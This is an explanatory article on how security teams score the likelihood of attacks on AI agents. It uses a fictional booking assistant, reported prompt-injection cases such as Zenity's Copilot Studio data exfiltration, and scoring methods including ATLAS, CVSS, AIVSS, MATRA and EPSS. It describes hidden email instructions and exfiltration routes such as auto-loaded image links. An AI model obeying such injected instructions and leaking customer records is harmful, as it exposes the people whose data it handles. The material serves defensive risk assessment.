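# Estimating the likelihood of attacks on AI systems from demonstrated exploits and deployed mitigations

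## What a likelihood score for an attack measures

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it do something its owner does not want, such as handing over private data or running a stranger's commands. Security teams don't have time to deal with every possible attack, so they rate them. One such rating is a likelihood score, which is a measure of how likely a given attack is to succeed against a given system within a stated period, expressed as a rating or a probability. Teams use it to decide what to fix first and whether a product is fit to launch.

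Someone scoring the likelihood of an attack on an AI system seldom has a long record of past attacks to count. More often they have a demonstrated exploit, an attack that someone has shown to work, on a comparable system. A system is comparable if its model, access, tools and defences are similar enough for the attack to be evidence about the system being assessed. There may also be a mitigation, a measure that should prevent the attack or limit its effect, such as a filter or a limit on permissions. The exploit should raise the score and the mitigation should lower it, but scoring methods differ on how much, and the differences are hard to make sense of until the score is clearly defined.

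### An assistant that reads strangers' mail

A small travel company might use an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and produces text, to answer customer email. The assistant opens every message sent to the company's public address. It can send messages and query the customer database, which holds names, contact details and bookings. A customer who asks whether Thursday's airport transfer is still on gets an answer in a minute, without the need for staff review.

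The attack is an email with hidden instructions to look up other customers' records and send them to the attacker. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is possible because a language model takes in the company's instructions and the customer's email as one run of text, with no firm boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security weaknesses, separates direct injection, where a user's own input alters the model's behaviour, from indirect injection, where the harmful text comes from an external source such as a website or a file. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection* adds a triggered form, set off by a user's action or a system event. An attacker's email fits the indirect form better, though not perfectly, because the assistant receives it as material to process rather than as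 orders from its operator. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect form.

The company is fictional, but its assistant closely resembles systems that researchers have attacked. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The replica monitored an inbox, could fetch customer records from a Salesforce database, and could send email. One email got it to return an entire customer-support file of about ten rows. Another got it to send dozens of customer records to the attacker's address without a human having to click on anything. The attackers already knew the names of the agent's files and tools, which they had extracted from it in an earlier round. Zenity Labs reports that the attack worked but not how many attempts failed, so there is no attack success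 rate (successful attempts divided by all attempts, under the conditions of one test).

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test closer to the booking company's business. The security firm built an AI travel agent that could create, look up and change reservations for dummy customers through chat rather than email. According to Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*, a simple prompt injection exposed several of these customers' records, including card details, and cut the price of a trip to zero.

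### Naming the attack, the system, the attacker and the period

No one can score a statement like "Prompt injection is a big risk for our assistant." In *A FAIR Taxonomy for Cyber Risk Scenarios*, Goyal, Scott and Tucker (2025) list similar sentences as typical of company risk registers, such as "Phishing is a big risk to our organization", and object that they don't describe what can go wrong. They recommend writing a scenario instead, which describes a probable loss within a set time and specifies the threat actor, method, asset and effect. For the booking company, the scenario might be that within the next twelve months, an outside criminal with no access beyond the public email address sends the assistant one or more emails with hidden instructions, and at least one other customer's record reaches the criminal.

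Each part of that sentence affects the score. A bored teenager and an organised gang will have different chances of success. If the company swaps the underlying model or gives the assistant a new tool, the old score no longer applies. The period matters most and is the easiest part to leave out. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT) Standard*, which sets out the Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) method, states that almost any event is possible and that a possible event will happen given enough time. A score without a period therefore has no fixed value, and no later event could show it to be wrong.

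Even official definitions of "likelihood" are ambiguous. The glossary entry *likelihood* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives "chance of something happening" as one meaning. Another is a weighted factor based on a subjective analysis of the probability that a threat "is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability". If an attacker is capable but very unlikely to attack, likelihood is near zero in the first sense and high in the second. Two teams who agree on every fact about a system could therefore report very different scores because they use different definitions.

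### Attempts, successes and severity

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* describes the usual way of putting the pieces together. The organisation estimates how likely it is that someone will start the attack, then how likely the attack is to cause harm once started, and combines the two. In symbols:

P(success in the period) = P(someone tries) × P(at least one attempt succeeds, given that someone tries)

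The second factor also depends on the number of attempts. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and an attacker whose first message fails can send another with different wording. The chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts, at a rate that depends on how much the attempts have in common and needs a separate calculation.

Keeping the factors separate matters because very different situations can produce the same score. Suppose one firm has a 20% chance of being attacked this year, and a 50% chance that at least one attempt gets through if it is. A second firm is certain to be attacked, and its attackers have a 10% chance of getting through. Both score 10%. But the first firm is safe mostly because attackers are unlikely to try, and that could change the week someone posts a working attack online. A better filter would help either firm by lowering the second factor, the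 chance that an attack gets through. An attack success rate measured in a laboratory is also relevant to that factor, but it is not evidence about whether criminals will try to attack.

The Open Group further divides the number of attempts into how often attackers come into contact with the system and the probability that they then act, which depends on what they expect to gain, how much work they foresee and how likely they think they are to get caught. The chance that an attempt succeeds, called "vulnerability" in the standard, depends on the attacker's capability relative to the strength of the defence. For example, a password that resists 80% of attackers will probably not stop one who is more capable than 90% of them. A chance of success therefore always applies to a particular population of attackers, and The Open Group warns against assuming they are all the most capable imaginable,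 since that estimates what is possible rather than what is probable. The warning is sound, but ranking attackers by skill fits prompt injection only loosely, because once a skilled attacker publishes the text of an email that works, an unskilled one can copy it.

A probability is uninformative when attempts or successes are nearly certain. For example, an organisation that expects several leaks a year learns little from a score of 99%. NIST allows for an estimate of frequency in such cases.

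Severity, meaning how much harm a successful attack does, is separate from likelihood. NIST define the likelihood of impact "regardless of the magnitude of harm", and The Open Group likewise keep the frequency of losses apart from their size. Risk combines likelihood and severity, which are easy to confuse in practice. When Zenity Labs reported their finding, Microsoft classed it as critical, which is a judgement about how bad the leak could be and should not be read as a forecast that such leaks will be common. Severity can also affect a likelihood score through the definition of success. "At least one record leaks" and "the whole database leaks" are different events with their own probabilities, so the scorer has to choose one before estimating.

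### Three levels of evidence in MITRE ATLAS

Many scorers begin by asking whether anyone has ever carried out the attack. A standard place to look is ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with matching mitigations and case studies, which the American non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. In September 2025 MITRE added a field called technique maturity, which records the level of evidence behind a technique's use. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

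- **Feasible:** someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** someone has shown it to be effective on a realistic AI-enabled system, in a demonstration or in a red team exercise, where testers play the part of the attacker.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

The middle label, "demonstrated", is narrower than the phrase "demonstrated exploit", which covers a success at any of the three levels. ATLAS has a case study of the Zenity attack. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, an unofficial copy of that record, classes the attack as an exercise, so it counts as "demonstrated" evidence. The copy links to no CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known software and hardware vulnerabilities), so a scorer who searched only that catalogue could miss the case.

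Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that users can now filter the catalogue by maturity to help them prioritize among emerging and mature threats. MITRE (2026) went further in its investigation of OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its users' own systems, and proposed to "gauge attack maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood". Its table lists data theft through an agent's tools, the last step of the attack on the booking assistant, as realized. The table lists prompt injection as demonstrated, while PromptRiskDB shows it as realized in the general catalogue.

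Maturity has some value as a proxy for likelihood. If criminals have used a technique once, at least some of them find it worth the trouble, which bears on whether anyone will try it. But the label describes the technique rather than any one system, so the booking assistant would get the same label with a strong filter or none, whether the period in question is next week or the next five years. A single incident anywhere is enough for "realized", however many attempts failed elsewhere. There is also no obvious way for the label to be lowered, since the emails that Zenity used did once work, even though Microsoft has since blocked them.

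### How far a mitigation has been tried

The evidence about defences needs grading as well. NIST marks each security control as planned or implemented and attaches an estimate of its effectiveness. For AI systems, it helps to record how that estimate was made. Five testing statuses cover the cases. The right-hand column shows how each would apply to a filter that would screen the booking company's incoming mail.

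| Testing status | What has happened | The mail filter |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The company intends to use the mitigation but has not switched it on. | The filter is on next quarter's list of work. |
| Deployed but untested | The mitigation is running, and nobody has attacked it on purpose. | The company has turned on a vendor's filter with its default settings. |
| Tested statically | Testers have run a fixed set of attacks, written without regard to the defence. | Testers send a published collection of malicious emails through it. |
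| Tested adaptively | Testers have studied the defence and changed their attacks to beat it. | Testers see which emails the filter stops, and rewrite them until one passes or the budget runs out. |
| Observed in operation | The mitigation has met real traffic, and someone has kept track of what it stopped and what it missed. | The company has a year of logs and has looked into every suspected leak. |

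Tests are divided into static and adaptive because attackers respond to defences. They may do so by waiting, picking a weaker target, using more resources or changing their method, which NIST calls "threat shifting". A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, so it can't capture these responses. The follow-up to the Zenity work is a small example of a static test. Microsoft issued its fix in April 2025, two months after the report, and Zenity Labs confirmed the next day that their original emails no longer got through. Their testing suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier, a program that sorts suspect text from harmless text. They warned that other wordings would get past it, but published no example.

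Mitigations do not always move through the statuses in order. A filter can run on live mail for a year without anyone seriously trying to beat it. A status also applies only to one version of a mitigation in one setting, so after a change of model or tools, a well-tested defence may again count as "deployed but untested". How much each status should lower the score is more contested.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

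Evidence of all these kinds has to move a number, and the standard rule for moving it is Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is then one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. (The "likelihood" in this term is a technical word of statistics and has nothing to do with the likelihood score.)

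Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a house's roof leaks, and then she notices a brown stain on an upstairs ceiling. Suppose also that 80% of houses with leaking roofs have such a stain, and so do 10% of houses with sound roofs, from old leaks since repaired. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 10 = 8. Her odds that the roof leaks rise from 1:4 to 8:4, or 2:1, which is a probability of about 67%.

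A clean ceiling would have lowered her estimate. Stains are absent in 20% of the leaking houses and 90% of the sound ones, a ratio of about 0.22, so her estimate would have dropped from 20% to about 5%. If the seller repainted all the ceilings last week, however, she would see no stain whether or not the roof leaked. The ratio is then close to 1, and she learns almost nothing from a clean ceiling. A second stain beside the first also adds little, because the same leak would probably have caused both. If she multiplies by a ratio for the second stain, she has to calculate that ratio given that she already knows about the first.

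For the booking company, the two hypotheses might be that a determined attacker's emails could get other customers' records out of the assistant, and that they could not. The Zenity result raises the odds of the first only to the extent that the result is more likely if the first is true than if the second is. The ratio of those two probabilities may be large if the booking assistant and Zenity's replica share a model and a design. If the booking company's database returns only the sender's own bookings, Zenity's replica would still have leaked, so the ratio is close to 1. Ten news stories about the demonstration count as one piece of evidence because they all report the same result.

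## Rating scales and scoring formulas

Bayes' rule requires numbers that the booking company doesn't have, such as how probable the Zenity result would be if the company's own assistant were safe. Finding that out could take months. Security teams in this position often use a rating scale instead. They answer a fixed set of questions about the attack and the system, then look up or calculate a score.

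The most obvious reason to work this way is that a team can rate a long list of attacks in the time it would take to test one of them properly. NIST (2012) presented its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* as a way to decide where managers should focus their attention. For that purpose, the order of the list matters more than the scores. If the booking company can make only two fixes this quarter, a crude score is good enough as long as it puts the right two at the top.

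Scores are also easier to check than an expert's hunch, because a colleague who thinks a rating is too high can look through the answers behind it and find the one she disputes. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) make a similar defence of the ratings in *MATRA*, a method for rating threats to AI agents. They accept that the ratings depend on expert judgement, and try to limit the subjectivity by using coarse scales and a separate, auditable rating at every step.

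A common scale is useful between organisations too. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that AI labs dispute the severity of jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards) that outside researchers report to them. Two groups have drafted scales for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adds up four ratings. One measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and techniques that are already public receive the maximum rating. Raters may then raise the total, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also uses four ratings and groups them into severity and likelihood. The Forum is taking comments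 until December 21 and advises against relying on its draft before then.

Finally, a scale produces a score even when facts are missing, often by assuming the worst. If a vendor announces a flaw but withholds the details, analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) score the flaw as the worst case.

### The likelihood steps in NIST's guide

Many later methods follow the structure of NIST's 2012 risk assessment guide, which has separate ratings for how likely an attack is to start and how likely it is to succeed. The first rating depends on the adversary's capability, intent and choice of targets, and the second on the system's weaknesses and safeguards. A lookup table combines the two ratings into an overall likelihood. Each rating has five levels, from very low to very high, and each level corresponds to a band on a scale from 0 to 100.

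The booking company would probably set the first rating high, since anyone can send it an email. The second is harder to set, and here the width of the bands matters. "Moderate" runs from 21 to 79, so if a new mail filter lowered the company's estimate of the attack's likelihood of success from 75 to 25, the rating would not change.

A newly demonstrated exploit is a reason to reopen the assessment. NIST describes a narrow "targeted" assessment, which an organisation can use to work out what new risks follow from a newly discovered vulnerability, or how past incidents should change an earlier result. It doesn't specify how much the rating should change. For mitigations, NIST advises organisations to use the results of their control assessments in the risk assessment, and to treat the failure of a deployed control, or the absence of a planned one, as a potential vulnerability. But it sets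 no specific requirements for the rigour of a risk assessment, so two firms could record the same "moderate" rating even if one hired skilled attackers for a month and the other only read the vendor's brochure.

### What CVSS assumes about exploits

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard severity score for software flaws. It runs from 0 to 10, and its owner is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that the base score measures severity rather than risk. Evidence about exploits enters through a separate metric called Exploit Maturity, for which CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* gives these values:

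- **Attacked:** someone has reported attacks on the vulnerability, successful or not, or tools exist that make it easier to exploit.
- **Proof-of-Concept:** exploit code is public, but there are no known reports of attempts and no publicly available tools that simplify them.
- **Unreported:** neither of the other descriptions applies.

These values describe one vulnerability, whereas the maturity levels in ATLAS describe a technique. Zenity's emails worked on a replica of someone else's agent, and Exploit Maturity has no value for an attack that worked on a similar system. Whoever scores the booking company's assistant therefore has to decide whether it shares a vulnerability with that agent. The published attack counts in full if it does and is ignored otherwise.

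A scorer can also leave the metric as "Not Defined", which is the default. Under FIRST's wording, which docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0* reproduces, the calculation treats this as "Attacked" to assume the worst case. The default probably applies often, because users of a product have to fill in the threat metrics themselves, as Mayuresh Dani of the security firm Qualys points out in SC Media's *CVSS 4.0 keys-in on threat intelligence metrics and OT, ICS and IoT*. Those without the staff to do so will use the supplier's score.

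For such a firm, news of a working exploit does not change the score, which was calculated from the start as if attacks were under way. Evidence can only lower the score, which happens when someone looks for exploits, finds none and enters "Unreported". This cautious rule is sensible for a flaw that nobody has investigated, but it means the same high number can indicate either that criminals are using the flaw or that nobody has checked. FIRST's labels help a little, since a score's name should include a "T" if the scorer set any threat metric.

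Even when scorers checked for known exploits, their findings could change a score only slightly in the older CVSS v3.1. Its exploit factor ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, so the absence of any known exploit could lower a 9.0 to about 8.2.

### Scoring the assistant with AIVSS

A CVSS base score describes the technical flaw, and the same flaw can do more damage inside an AI agent. OWASP gives the example of a database weakness in a passive reporting tool, which becomes far worse in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) therefore starts from the CVSS v4.0 base score and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March 19, 2026. It has two formulas:

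uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum covers ten properties of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are actively exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The default is 0.97. OWASP justifies this high default by arguing that demonstrations and attacks hardly differ for AI agents, since many exploits are plain language that anyone can reuse and attackers increasingly have AI systems that can turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit.

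The mitigation factor is 1.00 if defences are absent or ineffective. It is 0.83 if they are incomplete, hard to enforce or not validated under realistic adversarial conditions, and 0.67 if they are effective, validated and consistently enforceable in real operation. The factor stays at the default of 1.00 unless the assessor justifies a lower value.

Suppose the booking assistant's weakness to hidden instructions has an illustrative base score of 7.0. The assistant acts without human review, takes directions in ordinary language and behaves unpredictably, so autonomy, language and non-determinism each score 1. Tools, context, opacity and memory each score 0.5 because the assistant has these properties only to a limited degree. It has a fixed identity, works alone and can't modify itself, so the other three factors are zero and the sum is 5.0. With a public exploit and no mitigation, the uplift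 is 3.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.455, and the score is 8.455, which rounds to 8.5. The scores for the other combinations are as follows.

| Evidence of an exploit | No or weak mitigation (1.00) | Partial mitigation (0.83) | Strong mitigation (0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active attacks (1.00) | 8.5 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Public exploit (0.97) | 8.5 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| No known exploit (0.50) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

Without a mitigation, a public exploit raises the score from 7.8 to 8.5, which is still in OWASP's High band (7.0 to 8.9). The threat multiplier roughly doubles, but it applies only to the uplift, and the base score makes up most of the total. Going from active attacks to no known exploit cuts the unrounded score by about 9%, the same as the largest cut in CVSS v3.1.

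The effect of a known exploit on the AIVSS score also depends heavily on the base score. In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attack slowly shifts the goals of an online assistant. The base score is 2.1, and the AIVSS score would be 4.7 without a known exploit and 7.1 with one. In another example, an attacker gets an agent to infect internal systems. The base score is 9.4, and a known exploit raises the AIVSS score from 9.7 to 9.9. The formula leaves little room above a high base score, so evidence of a real exploit raises the score least for the most severe flaws. That may be tolerable in a severity score, but it makes no sense for estimating likelihood, because a flaw's severity has no bearing on how informative a demonstration is.

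The mitigation factor has a much larger effect. A strong mitigation multiplies any score by 0.67, so the highest possible result is 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP's ten worked examples all assume a public exploit and no effective mitigation, and seven score Critical and three High. If an assessor judged the mitigation strong in each case, all ten would drop to Medium. Even a strong mitigation can't bring a flaw with a base score of 6.0 or more down to the Low band. OWASP justifies this limit by arguing that agents behave in ways that even validated defences can't fully anticipate. It calls the 0.67 value, which the designers chose by consensus, provisional and expects to adjust it once organisations report how well their mitigations work.

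It can also be unclear where a mitigation belongs in the formula. If the booking company required a member of staff to approve every outgoing email, autonomy would fall from 1 to 0, but the score would fall only from 8.5 to 8.2, even though approval may be the best defence available. An assessor who also entered the approval step as a strong mitigation would get 5.5.

OWASP warns against averaging the scores or using decimals to rank findings within a band. The scores are ordinal, so the difference between 5 and 6 may not equal the difference between 9 and 10. They are also not probabilities, so a score of 8.5 does not mean an 85% chance of a leak.

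### The email assistant in MATRA

MATRA comes closer to a likelihood score, because the analyst rates each route an attacker could take. The case study by Van hamme and colleagues closely resembles the booking company example. A lone developer runs an online booking platform and uses the agent OpenClaw to answer customer support email. The agent can run commands, query the production database and send messages, and the developer gives it instructions through Telegram. A malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to a support email, hoping the agent will look up other customers' records and pass them on.

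The analyst first splits the attack into objectives that must all succeed. There are two in this case, which are to take control of the model's behaviour and to get the data out. Under each objective the analyst lists the available routes. For every route, a lookup table compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the route requires. The customer's capability is low, so the fit is high for a route that needs little skill, moderate for one that needs moderate skill and low for one that needs a lot. The analyst then rates the "residual success likelihood", the chance that the route works despite the existing controls, and combines it with the fit:

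| Fit between attacker and route | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Each objective gets the highest rating found within it, because an attacker will take the easiest route. The likelihood of the scenario is the lowest of these objective ratings, because the attack fails if any objective fails. A final table combines likelihood and impact into a risk score. When the impact is high, as it is for a leak of customer records, the risk is 9 for a high likelihood, 6 for a moderate one and 3 for a low one.

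In the default setup both objectives are rated high, so the risk is 9. The developer might then put the agent's command tool in a sandbox with no network access, so that the agent can no longer send data with a command. But the agent can still send data through the email tool and Telegram, which run outside the sandbox. Telegram loads images automatically, so an image address can carry the stolen data without anyone clicking on it. The highest rating for getting the data out is therefore still high, and the risk stays at 9.

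To lower the risk, Van hamme and colleagues add a list of permitted email recipients and a step that strips or rewrites web addresses carrying encoded data. They then rate every route for getting data out as low. The first objective is still rated high because reading customers' emails is the agent's job, but the lower of the two ratings determines the result, so the risk falls to 3.

That risk score of 3 depends on a debatable rating of the skill the attack requires. Under the combination table, a route with low residual success gets a low likelihood rating only if the fit between attacker and route is moderate or worse. For a customer of low capability, this means that getting the data out must require at least moderate skill. Yet the paper also describes the attack as needing no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message with embedded instructions. An analyst who took that description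 at face value would rate the required skill as low, which would make the fit high and the likelihood moderate, doubling the risk score to 6.

A demonstrated exploit would enter MATRA at the same step. The method has no separate entry for public exploits, but a published email that anyone can copy reduces the skill an attacker needs. In the default setup this makes no difference, since the risk is already 9. With both controls in place, a drop in the required skill from moderate to low would raise the risk from 3 to 6, even if the controls worked as well as before. Van hamme and colleagues also consider a more capable attacker, a competitor of moderate capability who is after the customer database. For a route that requires moderate skill, their tables would give 6 for that attacker too.

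The result also may not apply to the booking company, because its assistant has to reply to customers and the attacker may be one. If the recipient list includes every customer, the assistant can still send the stolen records to the attacker. Removing suspicious web addresses wouldn't help if the records were in the body of the reply. The company would need to restrict which records the assistant can look up in response to each email.

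Using the highest and lowest ratings is also only a rough substitute for calculating with probabilities. Suppose there are three independent ways to get the data out, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 87.5%, but the highest rating would still correspond to 50%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, and they advise analysts to look at all the open routes, not only the easiest one. The rule can also overestimate risk. If an attacker needs two independent successes with a 50% chance each, the chance of getting both is 25%, but the lower rating would still correspond to 50%.

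### Measured success rates and incident records

Some methods replace part of the judgement with data. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) calculates the likelihood of an attack by multiplying its feasibility by a success rate from published experiments. To estimate feasibility, the system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one type of attacker, including how easily that attacker can manipulate the model's inputs and how much of the output they can see. *FRAME* converts the answers to scores between 0 and 1, multiplies the relevant scores together and rescales the product to get the feasibility.

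To estimate the success rate, the software searches a dataset of published attacks for attacks of the same type on systems with the same characteristics. If there are none, it loosens the criteria step by step and gives less weight to looser matches. In an invented example, close matches succeed 80% of the time and get a weight of 3, while more distant ones succeed 40% of the time and get a weight of 1. The estimated success rate is then (0.8 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) / 4 = 70%. If the feasibility is 0.5, the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

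Of the scoring methods, this one deals most directly with the problem of comparable systems. It counts exploits on similar systems but gives them less weight as the similarity decreases. However, the weights are set in advance, and only evidence about how often attacks carry over could show whether they are right. The 0.35 is also a relative score, not a probability, because the rescaling compares each attack with the others on the list. The most feasible attack always gets a 1, even if it is very difficult to carry out.

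Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract the records from academic papers, then checked 50 of them by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, and language systems for far fewer, so scores for an email assistant would often have to rely on distant matches. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work, which would push the success rates up. In tests on six real applications, including an email security system, the results agreed well with experts' analysis, but this doesn't show that the scores predict attacks.

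*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. It scores each group by multiplying likelihood by impact, then adjusts the score for the setting, the applicable regulation, the technical exposure, the conditions of deployment and the risk that remains after mitigation. Finally, it uses Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs to show how widely the results spread. Muhammad and colleagues object to static scores because AI systems change with retraining and new data, and because mitigations become less effective over time. A range of results reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure, though it is only as reliable as the inputs.

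Incident records count failures that someone noticed and reported. They leave out failed attempts and systems that nobody attacked, so they can't provide a rate by themselves. Many of the incidents are also not attacks. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that OWASP's latest list of the main risks to language-model applications gave expert votes a weight of 75% and data from 6,639 incidents a weight of 25%. Prompt injection stayed in first place even though the records contain few cases of it. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the databases.

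That explanation is plausible, but the list of incidents could also be short because criminals rarely try prompt injection or because victims don't notice the leak. These possibilities would justify very different likelihood scores, and the count doesn't show which is true. By letting the votes dominate, OWASP avoided treating a lack of records as a lack of risk, but its top entry therefore relies mostly on opinion.

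### Credit for controls that nobody has tested

The most serious objection to many of these scales is that scorers hardly ever have to record how a mitigation was tested. They often have to record whether it exists, and sometimes whether anyone has tested it. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Risk Scoring* multiplies the risk by one minus the "implementation status" of the mitigation. A control that is incomplete, untested or known to have gaps has a status of 0.5, which halves the risk. A control that is fully deployed, tested and operational has a status of 1.0, which reduces the risk to zero.

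The table applies this rule and AIVSS to the booking company's mail filter, assuming the filter passed whatever test it had. Where a cell has two figures, the wording of the scale supports either.

| Testing status of the filter | Share of the score left in AIVSS | Share of the risk left in Agentic Threat Modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 100% | 100% |
| Deployed but untested | 100% or 83% | 50% |
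| Tested statically | 83% or 67% | 0% |
| Tested adaptively | 67% | 0% |
| Observed in operation | 83% or 67% | 50% or 0% |

Under the simple rule, the remaining risk from the Copilot Studio attack would be zero because Microsoft's fix was deployed, operational and, in a sense, tested, even though Zenity Labs expected reworded emails to get past it.

AIVSS handles this better because assessors must show that a mitigation is effective and validated before claiming the full reduction. But "validated" could mean that the filter stopped a fixed collection of old emails or that skilled attackers failed to beat it after weeks of trying, and both results can earn the same 0.67. The instructions are also inconsistent about untested defences. Assessors can claim some credit for defences nobody has validated under the description of partial mitigation, but under the explanation of the default they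 must assume no mitigation until they can demonstrate otherwise.

Van hamme and colleagues instead give little credit to defences that try to recognise malicious text. In their case study, an attacker's chance of taking control of the model stays high whatever the developer does, and the reduction comes entirely from limits on what the agent can do afterwards. For example, a list of permitted recipients works without recognising an attack, so an attacker can't add an address to it by rewording the email. Someone still has to check that the list covers every way the agent can send data out and that the software enforces it. Van hamme and colleagues name reliance on expert judgement as a limitation of their method, and suggest that data from attack benchmarks or operational logs could improve the ratings. FRAME already uses measured success rates for attacks, but its information about a system's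 safeguards still comes from the owner's answers to a questionnaire.

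## Forecasts from records of real attacks

With a rating scale, the scorer has to judge how interested attackers are. Since 2021, it has also been possible in conventional software security to forecast attacks from records of what attackers do. Each forecast is for a specific event by a specific deadline, so anyone can check later how often such forecasts came true. The forecasts cover only one factor in a likelihood score, the chance that someone tries the attack, and they work much better for ordinary software than for an assistant that reads email.

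### Exploit code as evidence of an attack

Attackers don't use most known vulnerabilities. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020), in *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction*, examined about 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018 and found signs that about 5% had been used against real networks. They also checked which vulnerabilities had publicly available exploit code. The following table gives their rounded counts.

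| | Seen exploited | Never seen exploited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit code published | 2,100 | 7,600 | 9,700 |
| No code published | 2,100 | 64,200 | 66,300 |
| Total | 4,200 | 71,800 | 76,000 |

Half of the exploited vulnerabilities had published exploit code, against 10.6% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is about 4.7. If nothing else is known about a vulnerability, Bayes' rule gives a probability of exploitation of about 22% once code is published, up from 5.5%. A working exploit is therefore evidence of an attack, but the initial probability is so low that an attack remains unlikely. Nearly four in five of the vulnerabilities with public code had no observed attack in ten years of records.

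A lack of public code is even weaker evidence. It lowers the estimate only from 5.5% to 3.2%, because half of the exploited vulnerabilities had no public code.

The counts also don't show whether the code or the attacks came first. Some of the code may have appeared after the attacks began, too late to help predict them, so the ratio for newly published code could be lower than 4.7. Public code may matter more for how widely a vulnerability is attacked than for whether it is attacked at all. In an older industry report, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction V7*, about a third of the exploited vulnerabilities had exploit code, and those vulnerabilities attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, across six times as many organisations.

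### What EPSS predicts

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) turns this kind of evidence into a daily forecast. FIRST, which also owns CVSS, publishes it for free. Each score is the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. The first version, in 2021, covered the next year, but users objected that they plan repairs by the month.

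The forecast comes from a machine-learning model trained to relate what people knew about a vulnerability on a certain date to what attackers did over the following weeks. The model adds up the output of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) lists 1,477 inputs for version 3, including the vendor, the type of weakness, the age of the vulnerability, the parts of its CVSS rating, mentions on Twitter, and whether common scanning tools can detect it. The record of attacks came from four networks of sensors and decoy machines, which logged 6.4 million observations between mid-2016 and the end of 2022.

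Published exploit code supplies three of EPSS's inputs, one for each of three places where people post it. Its effect on the forecast depends on everything else known about the vulnerability. The code doesn't have to work to be counted. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated testing of exploits, criticises EPSS for using the existence of code as a main input without verifying that the code achieves anything. Many public demonstrations only crash the target program and don't take control of it.

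Version 5 of EPSS came out on June 15, 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, an announcement by Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, reports better detection of risky exploit code and a refined conversion of raw output into probabilities. It also reports scores on a test that rewards a model for ranking exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1.0. On the same data, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. These scores are not percentages of correct forecasts, and they are not comparable with the 0.779 that Jacobs and colleagues reported for version 3, which came from different data.

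EPSS scores are much better than severity ratings for deciding what to repair first. In *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, Jacobs (2025) considers a company that repairs every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more. It would repair 50.7% of all vulnerabilities and catch 74.6% of those that attackers used in the next 30 days. If it chose by EPSS score instead, it could catch about as many by repairing only 6% of all vulnerabilities.

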